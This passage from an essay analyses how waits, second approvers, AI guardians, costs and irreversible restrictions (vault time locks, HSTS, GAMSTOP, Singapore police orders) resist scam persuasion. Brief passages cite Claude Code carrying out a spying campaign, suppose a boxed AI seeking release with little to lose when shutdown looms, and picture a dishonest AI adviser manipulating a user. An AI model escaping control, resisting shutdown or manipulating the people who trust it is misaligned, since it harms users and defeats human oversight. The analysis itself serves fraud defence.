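Either way, the caller loses his privacy, and someone who hasn't spent an hour listening to him may quickly see through his story. In the Singapore case, the runner gave the woman a letter supposedly from the Monetary Authority, and her grandson noticed that evening that it was full of mistakes.

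The bank's staff had an earlier chance to stop her. The bank told Mothership that they verified her identity, that she was calm and that she confirmed she wanted the money. Her daughter complained that nobody asked any questions. Even by the bank's account, these checks could not have revealed the deception, because she was who she said she was and did want the money. Her grandson succeeded because he examined the caller's evidence instead of her. A second approver should also check the story, not just Joan's sincerity.

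### Persuading the approver instead

If someone other than the user can lift a protection, a persuader may target that person instead. Companies face this risk with help desks, whose staff can restore access for employees who forget their passwords.

Clorox, the maker of cleaning products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023 that disrupted its business for months. In 2025, it sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for $380 million in damages. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox alleges that criminals rang the help desk and that staff gave them access without checking who they were. Cognizant blames Clorox's own security. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and not to manage cybersecurity.

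If Clorox is right, the attackers didn't have to persuade the employees whose accounts they wanted, because the help desk could act without them. That made the help desk a second route to those accounts rather than an additional approval. If Joan's caller has a 0.25 chance of getting both her and her daughter to agree, and an independent 0.3 chance of getting a helpline to unlock the guardian, the chance that at least one route works rises to about 0.48.

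Clorox also claims that its rules required staff to verify callers, and to email the employee and the employee's manager after a reset. It alleges that the person handling the calls did neither. An alert is little use if the person the attacker has just fooled has to send it. It would be safer for the system to send the alert automatically, to an address the help desk can't change.

Help-desk staff are in some ways worse approvers than Joan's daughter. They deal with strangers all day, most requests they get are honest, and their job is to solve the caller's problem. The daughter would know Joan's voice and could ask about something only the two of them remember. But she has no training, and a frightening story about her mother may work better on her than on someone at a help desk.

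### An AI as the second approver

Many people have no relative who can answer at any hour. An AI guardian could fill that role because it would always be available and a caller couldn't frighten it with a story about Joan's grandson being in prison. It would need the power to refuse an unlock as well as advise against it.

The experiments with AI guardians tested only advice, so they don't show how well this would work. The result again depends on a, the chance that the second approver agrees once Joan has. Suppose Joan would agree to unlock in 60% of scam calls and the AI would approve 20% of her requests, whatever she thought. The protection would then be unlocked in 12% of scam calls. But if the AI asks Joan for her reasons and the caller dictates her answers, it might approve 80% of her requests, which would raise the figure to 48%.

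So the AI's errors must have different causes from Joan's. The best way to do this is probably to give the AI information the caller doesn't control. If it can look up the receiving account, as bank staff can during a hold, it can refuse even if Joan's explanation is perfect.

Singapore is testing something close to this. The Monetary Authority, the police and several banks are studying whether AI models trained on data from many banks and public agencies are better at detecting scam payments. In a separate trial, police gave banks details of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported, which an AI that had only listened to the call could not have done.

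The AI that approves the unlock should also be independent of whatever misled Joan. If she asks an AI adviser whether the caller is genuine, and a copy of the same model then approves the unlock, the same false story may fool both. A different model could help, but models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes. Giving the approver evidence the adviser didn't have seems safer than relying on a different model.

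A widely used AI approver would have a further weakness, because an argument that gets past it once may get past it for every other user too. By contrast, a caller who finds an argument that works on Joan's daughter has learned little about the next family. Even if the AI made fewer errors on average than the daughter, a single flaw in it could do far more damage. The provider would need to notice when many similar requests suddenly started to succeed.

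It would also have to handle honest requests. Singapore's government acknowledged in a 2026 reply to parliament, published by Mondo Visione as *Written reply to Singapore parliamentary questions*, that even sophisticated systems struggle to tell a payment made under deception from a genuine one. A substantial number of the payments these systems flag are legitimate. Joan can ignore a false alarm and pay her roofer if an AI guardian only gives advice, but she needs some way to appeal if it can refuse the payment.

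That appeal is one of the ways to lift the protection. If Joan can overrule the AI herself, the AI is only an adviser again. A helpline that releases the money on the spot would be an easy way around it. An appeal to someone who checks the bank's own records would be slower but safer.

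## What each attempt costs the persuader

Even if a caller could get past Joan's guardian and her daughter, he would still have to decide whether she is worth the trouble. He spends time on the phone, pays for lines and stolen data, and risks being reported. A protection has an asymmetric cost if it is easy for the user to turn on and live with, but each attempt to have it lifted takes the persuader time or money, or risks exposing him.

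Singapore's Money Lock burdens callers more than customers, because customers may not need their locked savings for years, while a caller usually has to get each victim to make a trip. This difference depends on how rarely honest users unlock their money. Joan would hardly notice two trips a year, but if she made large payments every day, the trips might burden her more than they burden the caller.

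Such a protection can work even if Joan remains persuadable, because persuading her may take more time than a caller will spend. Suppose anyone who talked to her for 20 hours could get her to unlock the guardian and send her savings. By the reduction argument, the guardian is useless against a caller with 20 hours to spare. But a caller who doesn't know whether she has $180,000 or $180 probably won't spend 20 hours persuading her.

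In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) describes the traditional approach to security as protecting against every possible attack. He considers this appropriate where the stakes are very high, but wrong for for-profit crime against two billion internet users, because the criminals have limited gains and real costs, and need methods that work on a large scale. The reduction argument takes the traditional approach, since it is only about whether a persuader could succeed.

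### When an attempt pays

Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt. On average, an attempt pays if

s × G > c.

If Joan has a guardian, s is the chance that the caller gets both the unlock and the money, or u × h. The figures in this table are illustrative:

| Situation | s | c | Expected profit from a $2,000 target | Expected profit from a $500,000 target |
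|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 0.02 | $10 | $30 | $9,990 |
| Friction | 0.004 | $15 | −$7 | $1,985 |
| Friction, AI caller | 0.004 | $1 | $7 | $1,999 |

Without friction, the caller takes $2,000 from one person in 50, an average of $40 per attempt, or $30 after costs. With friction, he still succeeds with one person in 250, but he loses an average of $7 per attempt. If he gives up for that reason, the people he could still have persuaded keep their money too.

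The AI caller in the table is no more persuasive than the human one. Its attempts are profitable again only because they cost less. At a success rate of 0.004, an attempt breaks even at $8, so AI would only have to cut the $15 cost by about half. To make even a $1 attempt unprofitable, the designer would have to push the success rate below one in 2,000.

The $500,000 target is profitable for the caller in every case. Even at $15 an attempt, he would break even if he succeeded with three such people in 100,000.

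### Attacks on everyone

Many people take poor care of their security, yet most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by the economics of attacking many people at once. A criminal with only one target could look for the weakest point in that person's defences, but one who attacks millions has to make a profit on average, so his profit depends on the combined effort of all the users. In one of the paper's examples, a dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

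Joan's guardian might therefore also protect her neighbour, who doesn't have one. With the figures above, a human caller makes an average of $30 per attempt on people without a guardian and loses $7 per attempt on people with one. If he can't tell them apart, his calls stop making money once about 81% of the people on his list have a guardian. If he can, he will skip Joan and ring the neighbour.

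*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) analyzes attackers who have to guess whom to attack. It calls a person viable if attacking them would yield a profit. Attacking everyone is profitable only if the share of viable people is greater than C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the gain after subtracting that cost. This is the same condition as before, but with G as the net gain. If 1% of people are viable, the net gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

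An attacker who can't profitably attack everyone has to pick out likely victims, for example by where they live or work. In one of Herley's examples, a success yields nine times the cost of an attack. The attacker is fairly good at guessing, and ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy then depends on how many people are viable:

| Viable people | People he attacks | People he takes money from |
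|---|---|---|
| 10% of the population | 24.6% | 8.18% |
| 1% of the population | 1.63% | 0.34% |

In this example, when the number of viable targets falls by a factor of ten, the number of victims falls by a factor of about 24. The additional people who escape would still fall for the scam, but the attacker can't find them without wasting too much effort on others. Friction that made nine in ten persuadable people unprofitable to attack could therefore prevent about 96% of the losses, rather than 90%.

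Attackers also do worse if different people fall for different attacks. Herley considers an attacker who reaches 34% of viable people, then divides those people into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack. The share the attacker reaches falls to about 2%, although just as many people are vulnerable. This is a reason to give guardians different unlock paths, so that a script that works on one fails on the next. But a daughter who knows her own guardian's settings may then be unable to help with her mother's.

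These results come from a model, and real criminals may not choose their targets so carefully. But the model does explain why scammers keep using the Nigerian story, which most people know and laugh at. In a catalogue of scam emails that Herley examined, 51% said that the money was in Nigeria, and another 34% named some other West African country. The emails cost almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long conversation that takes work. Herley argues that a ridiculous story helps the scammer by putting off people who would reply and then back out before paying.

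### What AI does to the cost

The Nigerian scam needs a ridiculous story only because conversation is expensive. Herley points out that if an attack costs nothing, it is easy to make a profit as long as some people are viable targets, and gives spam as an apparent example. AI could make personal persuasion more like spam. If it can hold thousands of conversations at almost no cost, the scammer can tell a believable story and talk to everyone who replies, including the sceptics.

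Cheap attempts also help criminals who start with little money. Herley considers an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a first victim. If each attempt cost $1, he could afford 10,000 and would almost certainly find one.

Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) draws on more than 110,000 threats that the security company detected over a year. It concludes that AI is already making attacks easier to carry out, and that criminals rely heavily on it for fraud, including to imitate people in phone and video calls. Red Canary considers AI an improvement in criminals' tools rather than a revolution in their techniques. This fits the last row of the first table, where the persuader uses the same script for less money.

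The report also describes a spying campaign, detected by the AI company Anthropic in September 2025, in which its Claude Code system carried out roughly 80–90% of the tactical operations while people mostly supervised. Spying on organisations is very different from phoning pensioners, so this is only a rough guide to fraud. But if AI replaced the same share of a scammer's labour, and labour were the only cost, a $15 attempt would cost between $1.50 and $3, well below the $8 at which it breaks even.

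We can't easily measure how much AI has changed the cost of fraud. Red Canary acknowledges that defenders have limited ability to tell whether an attack used AI. If fraud rises, we may not know how much of the rise is due to cheaper attempts.

AI also doesn't make every step of a fraud easier. Herley notes that few programs produce cash, and that emptying bank accounts means recruiting and managing "mules", people who pass on stolen money. Someone has to collect a bank card or a bag of gold in person. Designers should therefore favour steps that require something AI can't easily provide, such as a person on the spot or a bank account that nobody has reported. Another confirmation screen only requires the persuader to talk more, which AI makes easy.

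Defenders can also try to make the persuader spend more time and effort. Herley suggests deliberately giving attackers more false positives, targets who take up their effort and yield nothing. Joan's guardian might answer a suspicious call in her place and keep the caller busy for an hour. This would waste a human fraudster's time, but an AI caller might not lose much by it.

### The risk of being noticed

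An attempt can also cost the persuader his cover. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all pass unnoticed is

0.99ⁿ.

The chance of raising no alarm is 99% for one attempt, about 50% for 69 attempts and about 5% for 300. A persuader is therefore almost certain to raise an alarm by ringing hundreds of people, but unlikely to by ringing only Joan.

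Friction makes a mass persuader more likely to raise an alarm before he gets any money, because he needs more attempts for each success. If he succeeds in 2% of attempts and no attempt both succeeds and raises an alarm, he has a 67% chance of getting some money before the first alarm. If he succeeds in only 0.4% of attempts, that chance falls to 29%.

But an alarm deters the persuader only if it has consequences for him. If he loses only a phone number, he can get another and carry on. Suppose instead that the bank closes the account he uses to receive money, other guardians start blocking his script, and replacing what he lost costs $1,000. A 1% chance of an alarm then adds $10 to the average cost of an attempt. For the AI caller with a $2,000 target, this turns an average gain of $7 into a loss of $3.

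Exposure can therefore still do the persuader serious harm even if AI makes conversation free. That depends on people reporting failed attempts and on banks and guardians sharing the reports. If Joan hangs up and tells nobody, the caller loses only a few minutes.

### One valuable person

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Scalable attacks reach vastly more people. To make up for this, a targeted attacker has to choose people worth more than average, so he needs wealth to be visible and concentrated in a few people.

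Someone who finds Joan's number in a list can't see that she has $180,000. Until AI callers are cheap, this may protect her from a fraudster who would need four months to befriend her. If he learns about her savings from stolen data or from something she says, an attempt with a 0.4% chance of success is worth $720 to him. The friction that made a $15 attempt on a $2,000 target unprofitable no longer deters him. He may also spend more to improve his chances, by researching her family or hiring someone to visit her.

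AI could weaken the distinction between scalable and targeted attacks. One system might befriend thousands of people at once, giving each the attention that a human fraudster reserves for the rich. It wouldn't need to know in advance who has savings, because it could find out over several months.

Herley points out that attacking the richest people in the world is not a sure way to get rich, even though everyone knows who they are. The attacker still has to get the money out in a way that nobody can reverse. A protection for rich people should therefore aim to make success unlikely, for instance by having a bank investigate every large payment. Adding a few dollars to the cost of each attempt makes no difference to someone who hopes to get $500,000.

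The condition for a profitable attack also assumes that the persuader wants money. The AI in Yudkowsky's box wants to get out, and it needs to persuade only one gatekeeper. It may value its release so highly that no ordinary loss would deter it. Exposure might deter it if its makers would shut it down after one failed attempt. But an AI that expects to be shut down anyway has little to lose by trying.

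### Moving to another route

A persuader whose attempts are no longer worth the effort may turn to other people or other methods. This is called displacement. Similarly, a gambler who blocks himself from licensed sites can look for unlicensed ones.

When someone opens an app from outside Apple's store on a Mac, a protection called Gatekeeper checks that the app comes from an identified developer and that Apple has found no known malicious content in it, as Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection* explains. Users could override a block by holding Control while clicking the app. Red Canary describes this shortcut as simple enough for criminals to coach users through.

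Apple removed the shortcut in macOS Sequoia, released in 2024. Users who want to open a blocked app now have to go to the privacy and security settings first, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024). Users can still override Gatekeeper, but it takes more steps. The case is therefore close to Joan's, although the criminals mostly gave their instructions on web pages instead of over the phone.

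The change seems to have had a large effect at first. Red Canary's *Threat Researchers Detect 4x More Identity-Enabled Attacks as Infostealers Continue to Surge* (2025) covers stealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and other private data. Among the company's customers, 95% of the year's stealer infections on Macs came before September 2024, when Apple made the change. If infections had been spread evenly over the year, between a quarter and a third would have come after the change, rather than 5%. But people don't all update their computers at once, so such a sudden drop may also have had other causes.

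Instead of asking people to open a blocked app, the criminals then asked them to copy commands and run them on their computers, often on the pretext of fixing a problem. This bypassed Gatekeeper, which checks apps. Red Canary's *Mac malware* attributes the move to Apple's change and reports that the new method worked rather well, partly because many Mac users were accustomed to installing software this way. Microsoft observed the same shift in a campaign that had relied on fake installers.

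Some of this might have happened anyway, since criminals were already using the method on Windows. But 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* (2026) also links the method's rise on Macs to the extra steps, and reports that it is now the leading way to deliver Mac malware.

Apple responded in 2026 with a warning that appears when users paste suspicious commands. About two weeks later, according to 9to5Mac, researchers documented a version of the scam that avoided the warning by sending users to a different program. The warning may still stop many attempts, because not every criminal necessarily uses this workaround. But the speed of the response suggests that finding a workaround can take little effort, and one criminal's discovery may save others the effort of looking.

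It is unclear whether total harm fell. Infections dropped sharply among Red Canary's customers in late 2024, but the company saw the use of stealers on Macs continue to increase in 2025. According to 9to5Mac, trojans (malicious programs that pose as something harmless) also rose from 16.61% of the malware that the security company Jamf detected on customers' Macs in 2024 to 50.32% in 2025. That share could rise even if the number of infections fell. None of these figures measures how much victims lost.

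They also don't show what would have happened if Apple had kept the shortcut. Criminals would have had both methods, and the increase in 2025 might have been larger. Harm could also have grown because more people were using Macs at work, which Red Canary says makes Macs a larger target.

Friction on one route is useful unless nearly all the frauds it prevents happen by another route instead. Suppose friction prevents 100 frauds, and the criminals then make 100 attempts on the same people by another route and succeed half the time. The friction has still prevented 50 frauds. On Macs, the new route may have worked almost as well as the old one, so the lasting benefit could be much smaller than the drop in late 2024.

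## Restrictions that the user cannot lift

Waits, trips and approvals leave Joan a way to lift her protection, and a persuader with enough time or money may get her to complete every step. The alternative is a restriction that she can't lift for a while. American banks adopted one in the 1870s, when robbers were forcing bankers to open their own safes.

### The vault time lock

By then, safes had become so hard to crack that few burglars could get into one before morning. According to My Time Machines' *A brief history of the time lock industry*, a collector's account, burglars instead kidnapped the owner or an employee who knew the combination, marched him to the safe and threatened him until he opened it. In October 1878, according to a newspaper report reproduced in *Manhattan Savings Institution (New York, NY)*, burglars handcuffed that bank's janitor and his wife, forced him to give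 up the keys and the combination, and left with $2.7 million in bonds.

One remedy was to require a second person. In 1868 the lockmaker James Sargent patented a pair of locks that could be set to different combinations, so that two people had to meet to open the safe. His application, quoted by the Hagley Museum, mentions burglars who "force the single holder of the combination to proceed to the bank". A second lock makes this harder, but a gang can still kidnap both holders.

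Nobody can open a vault with a time lock before a preset hour, even with the right combination, because a clock inside the door keeps the bolts shut. Sargent's 1875 patent, *Improvement in bolts for safe, vault, and other doors*, described such a lock as "beyond the control of the operator". In May of that year, robbers in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, took a banker's family hostage and ordered him to open the vault. He couldn't, because his bank had installed a time lock a few days earlier, and the robbers left without hurting anyone.

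Time locks existed by 1831, according to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, but bankers were reluctant to use a lock that barred "friend as well as foe" until the kidnappings changed their minds. They then bought time locks even though one could cost as much as the safe it went into. Sargent's company charged about $400 for its Model 2 in 1874. Makers fitted each lock with at least two clocks so that it would still open if one stopped. According to My Time Machines, there are no known documented lockouts from properly maintained mechanical time locks.

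The lock only had to hold until the start of the working day, when it typically opened. By then other staff were arriving and people were out in the street, so robbers who waited would have lost the advantages they had at midnight.

### Why inability can protect

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the general explanation in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956): "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

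The same reasoning applies to threats, which are pointless if the victim can't do what the threatener wants. Schelling's examples include the vault time lock and trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he adds that someone could escape extortion by having their assets legally impounded, or by breaking the hand they use to sign cheques. The secret ballot similarly removes the reason to threaten a voter, because she can't prove how she voted and the threatener can't tell whether she obeyed.

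The other side has to know about the inability, though. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other party can see and understand it. He adds that a party should appear immovable before the other side commits to a threat.

A robbery in September 1876 shows what can happen when robbers hear about a time lock only once they are inside the bank. Three members of the James-Younger gang entered a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, and told the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, to open the safe. He answered that it was on a time lock, but it was actually unlocked. *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, an account by the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, claims that the robbers believed him and never tried the safe. They left with $26.70, while $15,000 stayed in the vault.

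In other accounts, the robbers are less gullible. In Northfield Historical Society's *1876 Bank Raid*, they keep demanding that Heywood open the safe, hit him with a pistol and draw a knife across his neck. In Athol Daily News' *Joseph Lee Heywood*, Frank James concludes that Heywood is bluffing, because a bank would need its safe open at two in the afternoon. That doesn't explain why nobody tried the door. The robbers killed Heywood in every account, though his claim may have saved the money.

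A time lock therefore protects the banker best if robbers hear about it before they choose a bank. If they find out only after they have seized him, they may not believe him, or may hurt him in case he knows another way in.

### How persuasion differs from a threat

Joan's caller has no reason to hurt her when the money doesn't move. If her savings are locked and he doesn't know it, he only wastes his time. So a restriction can protect her from persuasion even if it is secret, whereas one that protects her from threats has to be public. If he knew about the lock, he might not call at all, but he would also learn which route to avoid.

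Persuasion is also harder to deal with than robbery because the victim may work against the protection. Heywood wanted the safe to stay shut, and even tried to close the vault door on one of the robbers, but if Joan believes her caller, she wants the money to move. She may ring the bank to complain, look for savings it has forgotten to lock, or borrow from her daughter. A banker who is being robbed will call for help when he can, but Joan may hide what is happening from anyone who could help her. The restriction has to hold against her efforts as well as the caller's, possibly for months.

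### When nothing weaker will do

A restriction that Joan can't lift will sometimes stop her from doing something sensible, so it is worth considering mainly where weaker protections fail. Suppose each attempt to get a protection lifted succeeds with a chance of p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2%, the persuader has a 6% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 90% chance within 114. Halving p only doubles the number of attempts he needs. As long as p is above zero, his chance of success approaches certainty with more attempts. A restriction that Joan can't lift makes p zero for as long as it lasts.

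So a protection that she can lift will eventually fail against a persuader who meets four conditions:

1. He can stay in contact with her through any wait.
2. He can win over everyone whose approval she needs.
3. He needs to succeed only once.
4. He gains more from trying than any attempt costs him.

Waits and approvals can't bring p down to zero for such a persuader, and he has no reason to stop before he succeeds.

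The independence assumption favours the persuader. Someone who has refused 50 times has probably worked out what is going on, and some people may never give in. If so, his chance of success levels off at the share of people he can persuade at all. But some people may say yes on the fifty-first call just to make the calls stop.

If the persuader can't stay in contact, a waiting period may be enough, since people drop their requests much sooner when nobody keeps urging them on. A caller who rings Joan from a new number every day, but whose calls her guardian usually blocks, is in this position.

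The fraudster needs every approval, so one approver he can't reach or win over is enough to stop him, whatever Joan thinks. She then can't lift the protection for him, but she can still lift it to pay the roofer. This makes a good approver better than a clock, which restricts payments to both men equally. But it is hard to find an approver good enough to replace the clock.

The caller may also need to succeed more than once. Suppose the guardian comes back on after every payment and never lets more than $2,000 through at a time. If Joan has a 90% chance of unlocking it each time, and the first refusal ends the fraud, the caller gets nine payments on average. The average loss is then $18,000, which is painful but only a tenth of her savings.

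If each attempt costs more than it brings in on average, a persuader will usually give up, even though he might have succeeded on the hundredth try. Raising the cost of attempts deters only persuaders who care about the cost, and AI lowers it. An AI persuader can also stay in touch with someone for a year more easily than a human can. The AI in Yudkowsky's box also meets the third condition, because it needs to be released only once.

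Even a binding period may not help much against a persuader who meets all four conditions, because he can stay in contact until it ends. The binding period works if, by the last day, he has lost interest, the money is gone, or something else has changed, as with a vault that opens in front of the whole staff.

### Browser errors with no way past

Web browsers have a modern restriction of this kind. When someone visits a secure website, her browser checks the site's certificate, a file that proves the site's identity. If the check failed, browsers used to show a warning that she could click through. An attacker positioned between her and her bank's site could then read her password if she ignored the warning, either on her own or because he persuaded her to.

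Hodges (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, set out a standard that lets websites remove this choice. A site that adopts it tells browsers to connect to it only securely for a set period. During that time, any certificate error makes the connection fail. Hodges advises browser makers to allow "no user recourse", meaning no button to proceed, so the user can only wait and try again. He calls clicking through such errors a recipe for an attack, and wants to leave no chance to "fool" users into a wrong decision.

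The engineers who wrote the standard disagreed about whether it should require browsers to give users no recourse. IETF's *failing insecure connections and user recourse*, a message from the mailing list of the body that publishes internet standards, quotes an early draft that did require this. Paul Hoffman objected that the IETF does not generally make such decisions for users. The person who replied agreed and proposed moving the words to a section of advice for browser makers, where they appear in the final text.

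HSTS avoids two problems that other guardians face. The browser can check the certificate, so it doesn't have to judge whether someone is deceiving the user. An honest user also usually loses little, because a bank whose certificate has expired has good reason to replace it quickly. Joan's guardian has no such test for a payment. A transfer to a thief can look exactly like a transfer to a roofer, so a guardian that blocked every suspicious transfer with no override would do far more harm than a browser that refuses bad certificates.

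### Gambling blocks

GAMSTOP blocks every bet with a licensed online operator in Great Britain for a period the gambler can't cut short. It doesn't test whether a bet is a mistake, so it also blocks bets he would never have regretted. He accepts this in advance because he expects his later judgement to be worse. In this analogy, the persuader is his own later wish to gamble. It meets the first condition better than any fraudster could, because he can't cut off contact with it.

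It also comes close to meeting the others. A gambler who wants to bet every evening has hundreds of chances a year to lift a block that he can cancel at once. If he has a 1% chance of giving in each evening, he has about a 97% chance of giving in at least once during the year. A block that he can't cancel for a year reduces this chance to zero on licensed sites.

How much good this does depends on how many gamblers move to unlicensed operators and how much they lose there. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 blocked gamblers with equal losses move to unlicensed sites and lose as much there as before. The block then prevents 70% of the group's losses. If those 30 lose twice as much on the unlicensed sites, it prevents 40%, and if they lose more than about 3.3 times as much, it increases total losses. An evaluation therefore has to follow people's total gambling, because counting registrations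 or checking that licensed sites turn people away would miss the losses on unlicensed sites.

An evaluation would also need a fair comparison, because people often register for such schemes when their gambling is at its worst, and some of them would have cut down anyway. If 100 people register and 60 gamble less six months later, the block might have caused all 60 reductions or only a few. Researchers could better estimate its effect by comparing people who chose a six-month block with similar people who chose a one-year block, during the months when only the second group still has to stay blocked.

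### Police orders against the victim's wishes

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 deals with cases in which banks and families can't convince a victim that she is sending her savings to a criminal. TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts* reports that the law is believed to be the first of its kind.

The act lets the police, and officers of the country's white-collar crime agency, order banks to stop a person's transactions. According to TRT World, they need compelling evidence that the person is about to transfer money to a scammer, even if willingly. The order suspends her accounts, her access to cash machines and her credit, though she can still withdraw money for daily living expenses. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days.

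Sun Xueling, then minister of state for home affairs, told parliament that the police would issue an order only after all other efforts to convince the person had failed. While the order was in force, they would keep trying to convince her, with her family's help. A deceived person would insist that she knows what she is doing, so the order doesn't end when she says so.

The government wanted this power because victims make the transfers themselves in most reported scams. According to Sun, they did so in 86% of cases in the first nine months of 2024, and these cases accounted for 94% of the losses. The average loss in these cases was therefore about two and a half times as large as in other scams. Sun mentioned a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a man she believed was her lover.

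Someone like him meets the four conditions better than Joan's first caller. He can ring every day, turn the victim against relatives who doubt him, and spend months on one large payment. The caller who wants everything within the hour doesn't fit the law nearly as well, because the police would rarely hear about him in time.

Such orders are difficult to judge by national figures. Singapore lost S$650 million to scams in 2023, and preliminary data suggested a 40% rise in 2024, to about S$910 million. The Straits Times' *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (2026) reports losses of S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, which is about S$820 million at an annual rate. Many other measures came in over the same period, and police reserve these orders for a few stubborn cases, so the orders would hardly change the totals even if they always worked. A count of orders would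 not show whether they work either, since a victim may send the money the day her order ends. The police would have to check how many people still paid the scammer in the following months, and how many had not been dealing with a scammer.

On 9 September 2026, parliament passed another law that restricts the scammer's account. The Straits Times reports that police will be able to have a suspected scam account disabled for up to 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. Joan can't pay into a disabled account however much she wants to, and she keeps the use of her own money. But the scammer can give her another account, so this works only if the police find his accounts faster than he can replace them.

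### Someone can always undo it

A defender of the reduction argument can reply that people made these restrictions and people can remove them. On this view, the persuader only has to find out who can remove them and persuade them instead of the user.

Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet has only changed "the locus and personnel of the negotiation". Schelling explains that this may still be enough, because the third party may be harder to reach or have less reason to give way. If the buyer makes bets with many people, bringing them all into the negotiation may cost more than the seller could gain.

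The regress is real, then, but a restriction can still help Joan if it replaces the old contest with one that is harder for the persuader.

How well a restriction resists persuasion depends heavily on who can end it early. Nobody inside a bank can open the vault at night, so there is no one to persuade. A GAMSTOP employee might be able to remove a block, but he has no urge to gamble himself, and one exception would encourage thousands of other users to ask for the same. Schelling describes a similar advantage for institutions whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A single customer can offer them little that would be worth damaging that reputation.

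The Singapore police are also likely to be harder to persuade than Joan. They have seen many romance and investment scams, they can look up accounts, and the scammer can't easily talk to them himself without risking arrest. He has to persuade them through Joan, using only what she can repeat convincingly. Getting parliament to repeal the act would take him even longer. Schelling's example is a government whose negotiators can't make a concession because Congress won't meet in time to change the law. A very capable AI might influence a legislature, but it would have to do so in public and over months, which would give other people time to respond.

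The vendor of a guardian could be an easier target than the user. The Clorox lawsuit suggests that a help desk may give access to callers who would never have got it from the account's owner. Exceptions are a particular danger because, as Schelling notes, someone can undo an opponent's commitment by convincing him that it doesn't apply to the case at hand. If a vendor lifts binding periods for medical emergencies, callers will soon falsely claim emergencies. The vendor is a harder target than the user only if its staff have to check evidence that the caller can't supply, or if nobody on the staff can lift the restriction.

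HSTS has a similar loophole, because a browser may let users delete the stored policy for a site. Hodges considers this useful when attackers have made browsers store a policy for a site that has no secure version, which cuts users off from it. He warns that deletion should be deliberate and that people shouldn't get used to it. In such a browser, HSTS is a user-reversible protection that takes more steps to switch off. A caller can coach Joan through them, though they are much less familiar than clicking a button marked "proceed" and so harder to explain.

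### Other routes and other days

The persuader can also leave the restriction in place and reach the same goal another way. A 1938 newspaper article in Papers Past reports that robbers stopped burning bank officials' feet once time locks made it useless, and blew up safes with dynamite instead. The banks could still lose their money, but the robbers now needed explosives and made a lot of noise. Even if the total stolen stayed the same, bank officials were much better off because they could sleep at home in peace.

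Hodges describes one way an attacker could try to get around HSTS. The attacker persuades the user to install a false root certificate, which makes her browser trust him to vouch for other sites. He then tampers with the domain name system so that her bank's real address leads to a fake site. This is much harder than getting her to click past one warning. It is easier for him to copy the bank's site at a slightly different address and get a valid certificate for that address. HSTS makes it harder to impersonate the bank at its real address, but it can't stop the user from visiting the wrong one.

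A gambler registered with GAMSTOP may need only a few minutes to find an unlicensed site. The block therefore protects him strongly against an impulse that lasts ten minutes, but much less against one that lasts all evening. A Singapore order takes a scammer more work to get around. He can ask the victim to borrow from friends or sell her jewellery, but either way she has to deal with another person, who may ask what the money is for.

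Time-limited restrictions also give the persuader a date to wait for. If victims of a long-trusted scammer gave up on paying at the slowest rate assumed earlier, about 12% would still want to pay after 180 days, compared with 70% after 30. Renewals are therefore important, as are the efforts of police and family in the meantime. A GAMSTOP block normally stays in place after its minimum term, so the persuader must still get the user to remove it. HSTS also expires, but each secure visit normally extends it. Hodges mentions that an attacker who can tamper with a computer's clock may make HSTS less effective.

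Finally, the persuader can try to keep the user from enrolling. This can work only if he reaches the user before she enrols, and the timing usually favours her. Joan can lock her savings months before the caller has heard of her. HSTS is similarly vulnerable on the first visit to a site, before the browser has learned the site's policy, and Hodges suggests closing this gap by shipping browsers with a list of protected sites. Singapore's police orders need no enrolment, so a scammer can't talk anyone out of enrolling, though he can tell the victim to keep quiet so that the police never find out.

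A trusted AI adviser is a harder case. If Joan has asked it about everything for a year, it will be advising her on the quiet Sunday too. It could tell her that she doesn't need a lock, or help her choose one with a gap. It might also recommend a restriction that harms her. Hodges warns that an attacker could convince users to set an HSTS policy that cuts them off from a site. A dishonest adviser could likewise talk Joan into locking up the money she would need to get away from the adviser, and she couldn't undo that when she changed her mind.

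## The price of taking the switch away

When Joan sets up a lock, she has to guess what she will need over the coming months. If she guesses wrong, or if the guardian mistakes an honest payment for fraud, a restriction she can't lift leaves her without a remedy until it expires.

### When the guardian is wrong

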